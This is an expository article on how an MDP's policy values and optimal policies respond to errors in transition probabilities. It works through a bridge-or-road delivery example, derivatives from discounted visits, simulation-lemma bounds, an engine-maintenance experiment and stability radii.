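# How an optimal policy depends on uncertain transition probabilities, and how to find the parts of a model that matter most

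## Uncertain transition probabilities and the questions they raise

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent making a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers have used MDPs since around 1950, at first mostly to manage inventories. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from rewards, uses the same model. To work out the best way to act, a planner needs to know how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Those probabilities are estimates or guesses, and some of them are wrong. Many of the errors are harmless because correcting them would not change the best plan, but others lead the agent to choose badly. Sensitivity analysis of an MDP is the attempt to tell the harmless errors from the harmful ones.

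### States, policies and value

At every step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. Each pair of a state and an action has a transition row, which lists the probability of each possible next state. The probabilities in a row add up to 1. The next state is drawn at random according to these probabilities, the agent receives a reward that may depend on the new state, and the next step begins. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Whether it holds depends partly on how the states are defined. For example, if a bridge gets weaker with every crossing, the state has to include the number of past crossings.

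A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, uses a broader definition that lets the action depend on the whole history. It then proves that when the transition probabilities are known, there are finitely many states and actions, and rewards are discounted, some policy with one fixed action per state does at least as well as any other, including those that use the history, whatever the starting state.

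Discounting makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t in the total, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of its full value. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that count. Grand-Clément also mentions the original interpretation from the 1950s, which may be easier to picture. At each step, the process stops with probability 1 − γ and gives no further reward.

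The value of a policy, from a given state, is the expected discounted sum of rewards it brings from there. The best achievable value V satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s, and r is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over next states, under the best action. V appears on both sides, but one can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, evaluating the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the process converges to the only solution.

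The transition row for s and a appears directly in this equation. The rows of all later states also enter through V(s′), so an error in one part of a model can change a decision in another. For a fixed policy, the values depend on the transition rows through the closed form v = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P is the matrix of the transition rows that the policy uses, I is the identity matrix and r is the vector of expected one-step rewards. Because of the matrix inverse, the error in v is not generally proportional to the error in P.

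### A delivery by bridge or by road

In a small example, a robot has to deliver a parcel to a house behind a gate. From the start, it can take the bridge or the road. The bridge leads to the gate with probability p = 0.9 and otherwise to a ditch, where the robot stays and gets no reward. The road leads to the gate with probability q = 0.4 and otherwise back to the start, where the robot chooses again. At the gate, the robot attempts the delivery, which gives a reward of 100 with probability m = 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The episode ends either way. The discount factor is 0.9, and the robot receives rewards on transitions, so it gets the 100 on the step out of the gate.

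The gate is therefore worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. The bridge takes one step to get there, which costs one factor of 0.9, and succeeds nine times in ten:

bridge = 0.9 × (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0) = 64.8

A robot that always takes the road may need several attempts, and its value R at the start appears on both sides:

R = 0.9 × (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × R) = 28.8 + 0.54 R, so R = 28.8 / 0.46 ≈ 62.6

Taking the bridge is worth about 2.2 more than always taking the road. The robot could also try the road once and switch to the bridge if it returns to the start, but that is worth 28.8 + 0.54 × 64.8 ≈ 63.8, which is less than the bridge's 64.8. So 64.8 satisfies the Bellman equation at the start, and "bridge" is the optimal action.

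The same values can be computed from discounted visits, which will also help find the influential probabilities. The discounted visits of a state-action pair are the expected number of times a policy uses it, with later visits counting for less. Grand-Clément shows that a policy's value is the sum, over all pairs, of its discounted visits to each pair times the expected immediate reward there. The bridge policy makes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 discounted visits to the gate, so its value is 0.81 × 80 = 64.8. The road policy makes about 2.17 discounted visits to the start but only 0.78 to the gate, which again gives 62.6. The bridge policy never uses the road, so no error in q can change its value.

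### Where the numbers come from

Suppose the estimate p = 0.9 came from 20 recorded crossings, 18 of them successful. If the true probability were 0.8, a record at least that good would still occur about one time in five, but the bridge would be worth 57.6 and the road would be the better choice. Twenty trials are too few to tell which route is better, and a realistic model has thousands of rows, many with fewer than twenty observations. Grand-Clément describes the natural approach of averaging the observed transitions and planning on the result, but warns that a policy that does well under these averages may not do well under other probabilities, even close ones.

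Sampling error can also bias the estimated value of a policy, even if the estimated probabilities are right on average. Suppose q is either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average is 0.4, as in the example, but the road is worth 51.4 in one case and 67.5 in the other. These values average to 59.5, less than the 62.6 the road is worth when q is 0.4. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports a 2007 result by Mannor and colleagues that approximates this bias, along with the variance, for any fixed policy when the transition counts are limited.

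Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value then makes things worse, because that policy is more likely than the rest to have errors that inflate its estimate. A planner should therefore expect it to perform somewhat worse than estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) call this the optimizer's curse. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, argue that the effect is stronger in sequential problems because the same skewed belief affects decisions throughout the planning period.

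When there are no records, people ask experts for the probabilities. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, call it unrealistic to expect an expert to specify thousands of parameters accurately. Their version of a standard test problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, has 5,832 states, and each state needs a row of transition probabilities for every action. They say that in practice experts tweak the rewards and probabilities until the resulting behaviour looks right.

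Modellers also leave things out on purpose. Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019) studied this problem in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, motivated by freight transport planning, where route histories hold little data on unlikely events and models often ignore them. The more accurate model replaces a row P with (1 − ε)P + εQ, where ε is the small probability of an event the simpler model treated as impossible, and Q gives the transition probabilities if that event happens. A planner who left out the ditch would set p = 1 and value the bridge at 72. Including the ditch with ε = 0.1 lowers the value to 64.8.

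Much planning and training now happens in simulators, which also have transition probabilities, even if nobody writes them down as a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on reinforcement learning's successes. A learned world model is a predictor that a system fits to its recorded experience and then uses for planning. It has the sampling problem described above, and a second problem is that it also makes predictions for situations the record hardly covers.

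Finally, the transition probabilities may change over time. A bridge that held nine times in ten over the summer may do worse after a month of rain. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, use one model in which the true probabilities are unknown but fixed and another in which they can vary from step to step within bounds. More data helps a lot when the probabilities are fixed, but much less when they drift, because old observations become outdated. In the delivery example, p, q and m are fixed, and the robot just has the wrong values for them.

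### Does the value change, does the policy change, and what does the mistake cost?

The nominal model is the set of transition probabilities the agent plans with, which may differ from the true ones. When a nominal probability is wrong, we can ask whether the agent's policy has a different value than the agent expects, whether a different policy is optimal, and whether the agent loses anything by following the policy that is optimal in the nominal model. These questions are easy to confuse. For example, Nilim and El Ghaoui open by claiming that optimal solutions to MDPs are "very sensitive" to the transition probabilities, which leaves it unclear whether the policy changes a lot or only its value does. They cite a handbook for the claim and do not test it.

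Epshteyn and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that flies a surveillance helicopter and has to photograph a target. The probability of crashing when close to the ground might be 0.9 or 0.95. They think it unlikely that the best policy depends much on which is right, and that seems correct, because the agent should stay away from the ground in either case. It is more useful to measure the probability of getting a good photograph from a given viewing angle, because that determines where the helicopter should fly.

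They give no calculation for the helicopter example. For a policy that does fly low, raising the crash probability from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the chance of survival and greatly changes the policy's value. The best policy stays the same only because it never flies low. Crash probabilities can still matter in other ranges. If low flight might fail either one time in a hundred or one time in a thousand, the difference could well decide whether flying low is worth it for a better picture. The effect on the best policy depends on where the uncertain range lies relative to the probability at which another policy becomes best.

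In their second illustration, an error affects the value but not the optimal policy. An agent in a grid receives a reward only at the goal and is wrong about the reward's size. Its estimate of how much reward it will collect may be far off, but heading for the goal is still optimal. In the delivery example, the probability m likewise affects the values but not the choice of route, because both routes lead to the same gate and a change in m scales both values by the same factor.

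The table shows the effect of changing one probability in the delivery example at a time, with the others kept at their nominal values. Regret is the value lost in the true world by following the policy that is optimal in the nominal model, which here is to take the bridge.

| True world | Bridge | Always road | Best policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as in the nominal model | 64.8 | 62.6 | bridge | 0 |
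| m = 0.6 instead of 0.8 | 48.6 | 47.0 | bridge | 0 |
| p = 0.86 instead of 0.9 | 61.9 | 62.6 | road | 0.7 |
| p = 0.8 instead of 0.9 | 57.6 | 62.6 | road | 5.0 |
| q = 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 64.8 | 67.5 | road | 2.7 |

The error in m reduces the robot's earnings by a quarter of what it expected, by far the largest drop in the table, but choosing differently would not have helped. With the error in q, the robot earns exactly what it expected from the bridge, so it can't detect the error from its earnings, even though it would earn 2.7 more by taking the road.

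The row with p = 0.86 shows that the best policy can change while the loss from using the wrong one is still small. Values change continuously with the probabilities, as Grand-Clément proves for discounted MDPs with finitely many states and actions, but the best choice among finitely many fixed-action policies can only stay the same or jump. The two policies are equally good at the point where it jumps, so using the wrong one just past that point loses very little value. The loss becomes noticeable only with a larger error, such as p = 0.8.

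"The value changes" can mean two things, which Kern and colleagues distinguish. It can mean the change in the optimal value, when the planner learns the new probabilities and chooses again, or the change in value when the planner keeps the old strategy. At p = 0.8, the optimal value falls from 64.8 to 62.6, because a robot that knows about the weak bridge takes the road. The value of the old strategy falls to 57.6. The regret is the difference between 62.6 and 57.6, which is 5.0. The small drop in the optimal value shows that p hardly matters if the robot will find out about the bridge in time, but it understates the effect of p if the robot will not.

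Value sensitivity is how much the value of a policy changes when a transition probability changes, and derivatives measure it. Policy sensitivity is how easily a change in a transition probability makes a different policy optimal. Measuring it requires knowing the distance to the nearest point where the ranking of policies changes.

### Earlier work

Ou and Bi, like Grand-Clément, trace the study of MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities to a 1973 article by Satia and Lave in *Operations Research*. In the following decades White and Eldeib, and later Givan, Leach and Dean, worked on MDPs with "imprecisely known parameters", mostly by putting linear bounds on the probabilities. Ou and Bi object that this approach takes a lot of computation and that the bounds can represent statistical uncertainty so badly that the resulting policies are far too cautious. Related work studies Markov chains,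 since an MDP becomes a Markov chain once its policy is fixed. In *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014), de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur warn of "unwarranted precision" in the usual models and compute with whole sets of probabilities.

The modern form of worst-case planning dates from the 2000s. Nilim and El Ghaoui, and independently Iyengar in 2005, showed how to find the policy with the best guaranteed result over a set of plausible probabilities. Their methods assume that the uncertainty in different parts of the model is independent, and they need little more computation than ordinary planning.

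Epshteyn and colleagues objected to this method because a policy that prepares for the worst possible world may be far from optimal in the actual one, and because the designer must quantify the uncertainty as well as specify the model, which is already hard. In 2008 they proposed using sensitivity to guide exploration instead. Their approach estimates how far each row of transition probabilities can change before the planned policy stops being optimal, then sends the agent to test the most sensitive rows first.

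Later work has mostly focused on scale and theory. In *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) compute derivatives with respect to uncertain probabilities in models with over a million states and thousands of parameters, and can identify the few parameters with the largest derivatives. The basic theory is also incomplete. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines the conditions under which something like the Bellman equation holds when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

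## Measuring how a policy's value responds to each probability

One way to measure the effect of an error is to change a transition probability, recompute the policy's value and compare. This works for any single probability, but a model with thousands of rows needs thousands of trials, and the results don't show why one probability matters more than another. A derivative takes less computation and is the product of two quantities, each with a simple meaning.

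### Visits times the difference between successors

Consider a fixed policy that takes action a in state s. In that transition row, move a small amount of probability ε from one possible next state, y, to another, x, and leave the rest of the model alone. Each time the agent takes a in s, it now has an extra chance ε of landing in x when it would otherwise have landed in y. Landing in x is worth the reward on the way there plus the discounted value of being there, which is r(s, a, x) + γ v(x). Landing in y is worth r(s, a, y) + γ v(y). On every visit to the pair, the agent gains ε times the difference. Multiplying by the discounted visits d(s, a) adds up these gains over time, and dividing by ε gives the derivative of the policy's value:

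d(s, a) · ( [r(s, a, x) + γ v(x)] − [r(s, a, y) + γ v(y)] )

The shift in probability also changes the visits and the values by amounts proportional to ε. The effect of these changes on the total gain is of order ε², so it disappears in the limit.

The first factor depends on what happens before the agent reaches the row. The row has few discounted visits if the agent reaches it late or with low probability. If the agent uses the row at every step, the number of discounted visits equals the effective horizon, which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

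The second factor depends on what happens afterwards, especially whether the agent can recover from the worse outcome. Ortner (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proves a version of this for long-run average rewards. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1 and every state can reach every other, the total advantage of starting in one state rather than another is at most the expected number of steps from the first to the second. This is because each step before the process reaches the second state can gain at most 1, and from then on its prospects are the same as if it had started there. By the same argument, the advantage is also at most the expected number of steps from the second state to the first, so a mistake that the agent can soon undo loses little reward. Ortner's assumption that every state can reach every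 other rules out states like the ditch, from which there is no way back.

The table applies the formula to the delivery example, first for the policy of taking the bridge and then for the policy of always taking the road.

| Policy | Probability | Discounted visits | Difference between successors | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | p (bridge holds) | 1 | 72 | 72 |
| Bridge | m (delivery works) | 0.81 | 100 | 81 |
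| Bridge | q (road gets through) | 0 | 13.7 | 0 |
| Always road | p | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Always road | m | 0.78 | 100 | 78.3 |
| Always road | q | 2.17 | 15.7 | 34.0 |

The bridge policy crosses the bridge once, at the first step, so the visit count for p is 1. Reaching the gate is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 and reaching the ditch is worth nothing, so the derivative with respect to p is 72, and a fall of 0.01 in p lowers the policy's value by 0.72. For m, the difference in value between the two outcomes is the full reward of 100, and the gate has 0.81 discounted visits, so the derivative is 81.

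A failure lowers the value less when the robot can recover from it. A failure on the bridge lowers the value by 72, because the robot stays in the ditch. Under the road policy, a failure on the road lowers it by only 15.7, because the robot returns to the start and needs 2.5 attempts on average to get through. The road policy's derivative with respect to q is still high, at 34.0, because the robot may use the road several times.

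### Where the probability comes from

The entries in a transition row must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others. In the delivery example, every row has two successors, so any probability taken from one goes to the other. With three or more successors, "the derivative with respect to p" is ambiguous until the modeller specifies how the other entries change to compensate.

Suppose a storm sometimes makes the robot turn back halfway across the bridge and return to the start. Moving probability from the gate to the start changes the bridge policy's value at a rate of 0.9 × (64.8 − 80) ≈ −13.7. Moving it from the gate to the ditch changes the value at a rate of −72. For the same drop in the probability of reaching the gate, the loss is about five times as large when that probability moves to the ditch.

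Epshteyn and colleagues deal with this by choosing one successor in each row as a reference. When another successor's probability changes, the reference's changes by the opposite amount, so a row with n possible successors has n − 1 free probabilities. Kern and colleagues mix the whole row P with another distribution Q, as (1 − ε)P + εQ, which scales down all the old probabilities by the same factor. Both conventions are sound, but they give different derivatives. Mixing the bridge's row with a distribution that puts all its probability on the gate gives a derivative of 7.2 instead of 72, because the probability of reaching the gate then rises by only 0.1ε. Anyone who compares sensitivities from two studies should check which convention each one uses.

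Both are special cases of one rule. If the entries of the row change at rates u(s′) that add up to zero, the derivative is d(s, a) times the sum of u(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)] over all successors s′. Because the rates add up to zero, the derivative depends on the successors' values only through the differences between them.

### Computing the derivatives

A program that can evaluate policies can also compute these derivatives. Epshteyn and colleagues prove this as a lemma. The value of a fixed policy satisfies v = r + γPv. Differentiating both sides with respect to one probability in the row of state s gives an equation for D, the derivative of the value from every starting state:

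D = g + γPD

This has the same form as the equation for v, with g in place of the reward. The vector g is zero except at s, where it equals the difference in value between the two successors. The derivative is therefore the value the policy would have if the only reward were that difference, collected at each visit to s. For q under the road policy, g is 15.7 at the start, and the robot returns there with probability 0.6. So D = 15.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 × D, which gives 34.0, as in the table.

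In Epshteyn and colleagues' version, rewards depend only on the state and the action, so the difference contains only the discounted values of the successors. The printed lemma mistakenly puts the same +1 and −1 in every row of the matrix that defines the change. They belong only in the row of s, since no other row changes.

The lemma needs one policy evaluation for each free probability, which is slow in a large model. It is much faster to compute the two factors separately. One evaluation gives v. A second linear system gives the discounted visits from a chosen start:

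d(s′) = start(s′) + γ Σ d(s) P(s′ | s)

Here start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and P is the transition matrix under the policy. After solving these two systems, the planner can compute each derivative in the model with one subtraction and one multiplication. Badings and colleagues give a closed form with the same structure for undiscounted total rewards. It multiplies the starting distribution by (I − P)⁻¹ and then by the immediate effect of the changed probability. The product of the first two terms gives the expected visits to each state, which are the same whichever probability changes. If several rows share a probability, the formula adds their contributions.

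The lemma is better for finding how one probability affects the value from every starting state, and the method based on visits is better when the starting state is fixed and the effect of every probability is needed.

### When a derivative of zero misleads

Under the bridge policy, the derivative for q is zero because the policy never takes the road. But q still matters, because taking the bridge is a mistake if q is really 0.6. The policy avoids the road only because the road looked slightly worse under the nominal model, and an error in q may have caused that.

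Badings and colleagues published a similar example, in which a vehicle delivers a package by following a set route across a grid with five types of terrain, each with its own probability of slipping. The estimated slipping probability on the third terrain is 0.63 and the true one is 0.45. This is the second-largest error of the five, but the derivative of the predicted travel time with respect to this probability is exactly zero because the route never crosses that terrain. Zero is correct for predicting the travel time on this route. If the vehicle could choose its route, however, the third terrain would still be worth studying, because it is less slippery than estimated and a route across it might be faster.

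The largest derivative can also mislead. In the delivery example, the largest is 81, for m, which can't affect the choice of route. Someone who used these derivatives to decide what to measure would start with m and never measure q, even though q can affect that choice.

Subtracting the rival policy's derivatives shows how each probability affects the bridge's lead over the road. The lead changes at a rate of 72 for p, −34.0 for q and only 2.7 for m. The remaining effect of m changes the size of the lead but can't reverse it. These rates don't give the distance at which the ranking reverses, which the stability radius measures.

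### Exact differences for larger errors

A derivative describes the effect of very small changes, and estimates are often wrong by more than that. Its predictions are still exact for errors of any size if the value is a straight line in the probability, which is the case when the policy can never return to the row after using it. For example, the bridge policy's value is 72p for every p. The road policy may return to the start, and its value is a curve. The derivative of 34.0 predicts values of 69.4 at q = 0.6 and 55.8 at q = 0.2, but the true values are 67.5 and 51.4.

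There is an exact formula for errors of any size. Write P and v for the transition matrix and the values in the nominal model, and P′ and v′ for those in the true world, under the same policy. To keep the algebra short, let the rewards be the same in both. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

v′ − v = γP′v′ − γPv = γ(P′ − P)v + γP′(v′ − v)

The second step adds and subtracts γP′v. The first term on the right is the nominal model's one-step error, which is the mistake the planner makes by using the wrong probabilities for one step and valuing the next state at v. The second term carries the remaining difference forward through the true world. Repeating the substitution adds up the one-step errors along the true path of the process:

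true value − nominal value = Σ d′(s, a) · (one-step error at s, a)

Here d′ is the discounted number of visits in the true world. If rewards depend on the next state, the one-step error includes the change in expected reward. For the road at q = 0.6, the one-step error is 0.2 × 15.65 = 3.13. The robot gets through more often in the true world, so it makes only 1.56 discounted visits to the start, compared with 2.17 in the nominal model. Multiplying 3.13 by 1.56 gives 4.9, the difference between 67.5 and 62.6. At q = 0.2 the robot makes 3.57 discounted visits, and the loss is 11.2. Overestimating q therefore causes a larger error in the value than underestimating it by the same amount, because the robot returns to the bad road more often.

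The formula also handles several errors at once. Suppose p is 0.8 and m is 0.6, which lowers the bridge policy's value from 64.8 to 43.2. The error in p contributes 1 × (−0.1 × 72) = −7.2. The error in m contributes 0.72 × (−0.2 × 100) = −14.4, because the robot makes only 0.72 discounted visits to the gate when p is 0.8. Together they account for the whole loss of 21.6. Adding up the derivatives would give a loss of 23.4, because it also counts failed deliveries by robots that are already in the ditch.

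When errors interact, there is no single correct way to divide the loss between them, so one should not read too much into this split. Another exact version of the formula, which uses the nominal visits and the true values, gives the same total but assigns 5.4 to p and 16.2 to m.

### The optimal value and ignored events

So far the policy has stayed fixed, but the optimal value also allows the agent to choose a new policy when the probabilities change. With finitely many states and actions, the optimal value is the maximum value among finitely many fixed-action policies. If one policy is strictly the best, it remains the best after a small enough change, so the optimal value has the same derivative as that policy's value. At p = 0.9, both derivatives are 72.

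They can differ where two policies tie. Somewhere between p = 0.86 and p = 0.9, the two routes are equally good. If p rises from there, the robot takes the bridge and the optimal value grows at a rate of 72. If p falls, the robot takes the road and the optimal value stays the same. The optimal value therefore has a kink at that point. In general, its rate of change in a given direction is the largest of the tied policies' rates in that direction.

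Kern and colleagues prove a much more general result for problems with a fixed number of steps, including those with infinitely many states. They show that replacing P with (1 − ε)P + εQ changes the optimal value by approximately ε times a derivative, which they give explicitly. They build this derivative from the derivatives for fixed strategies. With finitely many states and actions, a planner can compute the derivative for a fixed strategy by working backwards from the last step, as in ordinary planning for such problems.

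Their theorem also shows that the approximation is good for many alternatives Q at the same time. For the optimal value, this holds over any relatively compact collection, roughly meaning a collection that finitely many of its members can approximate to any desired accuracy. For a fixed strategy, it holds over any bounded collection. Without this, ε might have to be much smaller for one Q than for another, and comparing their derivatives would be unreliable. Müller had shown in the 1990s that, under some structural assumptions, the optimal value varies continuously with the transition probabilities. The derivative also gives the rate of change for each alternative.

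Kern and colleagues want this rate so that engineers can check whether a rare event missing from their model is worth adding, before they pay for data on it. If the event has little effect on the policy's value, the simpler model is good enough.

An event's first-order effect on the policy's value is its probability times the number of visits to the row times the loss when it happens, so a very rare event can matter more than a fairly common one. In the delivery example, the 10% chance of the ditch lowers the bridge's value by only 7.2, from 72 to 64.8. If instead 1% of crossings destroyed the robot, with a penalty of 1,000, the loss would be 1,072, counting the missed delivery. The bridge's value would then fall by 10.7 to 61.3, below the road's 62.6, and the road would be the better choice.

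The method can only assess events that someone has thought of, because the modeller has to supply Q and, if the event leads to a state outside the model, a value for that state. A rare event on the road would have a derivative of zero as long as the bridge is strictly better, for the same reason that the derivative for q is zero.

### A bound that covers every row

When a planner knows only that no row is off by more than a certain amount, the simulation lemma limits the error in the value of any policy. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, in work on efficient exploration. Let δ be the largest total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities) between a nominal row and the true one. If the rewards are known exactly and lie between 0 and 1, and the effective horizon is H, the usual form of the lemma limits the error to H(H − 1)δ.

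Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this is too pessimistic for long horizons. The standard proof lets a further δ of probability go astray at every step, so after enough steps more than all of it is in the wrong place. Lobel and Parr follow the overlap between the two worlds instead, meaning the probability that their distributions over states have in common. At each step at least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives, so after t steps at least (1 − δ)^t is left. Only the rest can earn a different reward, and the difference is at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

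error ≤ H(H − 1)δ / (1 + (H − 1)δ)

Lobel and Parr state the result in an equivalent form, using the sum of absolute differences, which is 2δ, and the discount factor in place of H. For very small errors, the new bound is nearly the same as the old one. The table shows how the two bounds differ as the horizon grows, for δ = 0.01.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Usual bound | Tight bound |
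|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

If one percent of the probability is in the wrong place, the value may be off by about 8% of its maximum at a horizon of 10, and by about half at a horizon of 100. At a horizon of 1,000, the usual bound on this error is ten times the largest value any policy could have, so it is useless.

Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state worlds to show that no smaller bound is correct for all models. In the first world, the agent collects a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the second, it has a probability δ at every step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. By the exact formula, the agent makes H / (1 + (H − 1)δ) discounted visits to the rewarding state in the second world. The one-step error in that state is (H − 1)δ, and multiplying it by the number of visits gives the bound. The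 worst case therefore requires an agent that uses the wrong row at every step until it leaves the rewarding state, and that collects no reward afterwards.

In most models, an error in a transition probability changes a policy's value by much less than the tight bound. In the delivery example, an error of 0.1 in p changes the bridge policy's value by 7.2, while the bound, scaled up to rewards of 100, is 474. The bound is so much larger because it covers models with a reward of 100 at every step, and the robot can make only one delivery.

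The lemma also limits regret. The nominal model's value estimate may be too high for the policy that is optimal in that model and too low for the true optimal policy. Each error is at most the lemma's bound, so regret is at most twice the bound. For δ = 0.01, this limit is 1.65 at a horizon of 10. At a horizon of 100 it is 99.5, which guarantees almost nothing because regret cannot exceed 100 anyway.

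### The bound and the actual error in an experiment

Rawat measured both sides of the simulation lemma in a small model of engine maintenance. A bus engine has low or high mileage, and in each period a manager keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and leads to high mileage with probability 0.5. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2 and leaves it at high mileage. Replacement costs 0.5 and returns the engine to low mileage. The discount factor is 0.9, and the best policy is to keep a low-mileage engine and replace a high-mileage one.

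Rawat sampled every state-action pair, estimated the transition probabilities and solved the estimated model, repeating this 200 times for each of eight sample sizes. With 25 samples per pair, the optimal value in the estimated model was off by 0.50 on average, while the bound averaged 14.0. With 5,000 samples per pair, the average error was 0.036 and the average bound was 1.02. The bound held in all 1,600 estimated models, but it was about 28 times the average error at both of these sample sizes.

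Part of the gap arises because Rawat used an older form of the lemma, which allows rewards between −1 and 1. Lobel and Parr's tight form, scaled to the actual reward range of −0.5 to 1, gives about 6.2 at the average estimation error with 25 samples. This is still twelve times the error that occurred.

The derivative predicts the error far better. Starting at low mileage, the best policy makes 6.90 discounted visits to the low-mileage state. The values of the two successors differ by only 0.93, because the manager can replace a worn engine and start again. The magnitude of the derivative is the product of these two numbers, 6.42. With 25 samples, the estimated probability was off by 0.078 on average. Multiplying this by the derivative's magnitude predicts an error in value of 0.50, which is what Rawat found. This calculation uses the true model, which a planner doesn't have, but a planner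 can calculate the discounted visits and the difference in value from the estimated model.

The estimated model also led to the right policy in all 1,600 runs, because sampling error could not change the best policy in this model. Three of its four transition rows are deterministic, so any sample estimates them perfectly. The only row with sampling error is the one for keeping a low-mileage engine, and solving the model for every value of that row's probability from 0 to 1 gives the same best policy. The runs therefore don't show how well policies withstand estimation errors in other models.

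## Finding how far a probability can move before another policy is better

In Rawat's engine model, the same policy is best whatever the uncertain probability is. In the delivery example, the robot should stop using the bridge once p falls from 0.9 to 0.870. The stability radius of a transition row is the smallest change to the row, in total variation distance, at which the nominal optimal policy stops being optimal. When a row has only two successors, the total variation distance is the change in the probability, so the radius for p is 0.030.

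### The set of rows that leave the policy optimal

We fix the whole nominal model except the row for one state s and one action a, which can be any distribution over its successors. The possible rows form a line segment if there are two successors, a triangle if there are three, and a simplex in general. Each corner is a row that puts all the probability on one successor.

The nominal row is a point in the simplex. It lies inside the set of rows for which the nominal policy is at least as good as every other policy. Epshteyn and colleagues call this set C. The stability radius is the distance from the nominal row to the nearest edge of C. If C fills the whole simplex, no error in this row can make the policy suboptimal, and the radius is infinite.

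*Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani and Proutiere, 2021) shows that the nominal policy stops being optimal exactly when, in some state, the agent would do better by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. If no such deviation helps, the policy's values satisfy the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the optimal value. With ten states and four actions in each, checking these deviations takes 30 comparisons, while comparing the nominal policy with every other fixed-action policy would take about a million.

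The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the next best one. At the start, the bridge is worth 64.8, and trying the road once before switching to the bridge is worth 63.8, so the gap is 1.0. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) includes a stability theorem showing that when the values of all actions change only a little, states with a large gap keep their best action, and only states with a small gap can switch. The theorem covers changes in the values of actions, but how far a probability has to move to produce such a change depends on the row.

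### Rows that the policy does not use

Suppose the nominal policy takes some other action in s, so it never uses the row for a. Changing the row then has no effect on the policy's values V. The only comparison it affects is the one between V(s) and the value of taking a once. Write x(s′) for the probabilities in the row and

w(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

for what it is worth to land in s′. The nominal policy stays optimal as long as

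Σ x(s′) w(s′) ≤ V(s)

The numbers w(s′) and V(s) are constants here, so the left-hand side is linear in the row and the edge of C is a flat plane. The quickest way to reach it is to move probability from the successor with the lowest w to the one with the highest. Each unit of probability moved this way raises the sum by the difference between the two, which gives

radius = (V(s) − value of taking a once) / (highest w − lowest w)

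This assumes that the worst successor has enough probability to move. If it doesn't, the planner moves all of it and continues with the next worst. If a is worth less than V(s) even with all the probability on its best successor, the edge doesn't exist, and changing the row alone can never change the optimal policy.

For the road, landing at the gate is worth 72 and landing back at the start is worth 0.9 × 64.8 = 58.3. These values differ by 13.7 and the gap is 1.01, so the radius is 1.01 / 13.7 = 0.074. The road becomes the better route when q reaches 0.474.

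The calculation uses the value of taking the road once and the bridge afterwards, which is a straight line in q. The value of always taking the road is a curve in q, but the calculation still works because the two values are equal at the edge, where the start is worth 64.8 whichever route the robot takes next time.

A planner can compute all these radii from one solution of the nominal model. With four actions per state, the policy doesn't use three quarters of the rows.

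### Rows that the policy uses

A change in a row that the policy uses changes the policy's value in every state from which the agent can reach s, so it affects both sides of the comparison. If p falls by 0.01, the bridge plan loses 0.72. The plan that tries the road first loses 0.39, because the robot may come back to the start and then take the bridge. The gap of 1.01 between the plans therefore closes at a rate of 33 per unit of p, which gives a radius of about 0.030 for p. Ignoring the road plan's loss and dividing the gap by the 72 that separates the gate from the ditch would give a radius of 0.014, less than half the correct value.

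Al Marjani and Proutiere show that a new action in state s can become better only if two effects together exceed its gap. The first is the change in the action's own reward and transition probabilities, calculated with the old values. The second is the change in the values themselves. The change in the value of s counts with a negative sign, because it also changes the value of the action the policy already takes there.

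A policy's value is a ratio of two linear functions of any row it uses. To see this, follow the agent from s until it next returns to s. After it lands in s′, let A(s′) be the discounted reward it expects to earn before returning. Let F(s′) be the expected discounting by the time it returns, counting zero if it never does. Neither quantity depends on the row, because the agent doesn't use the row again until it is back in s. The value of s is what the agent earns before returning plus the discounted value of being in s again:

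v(s) = Σ x(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γA(s′) + γF(s′) v(s) ]

Solving for v(s) gives

v(s) = Σ x(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γA(s′) ] / ( 1 − γ Σ x(s′) F(s′) )

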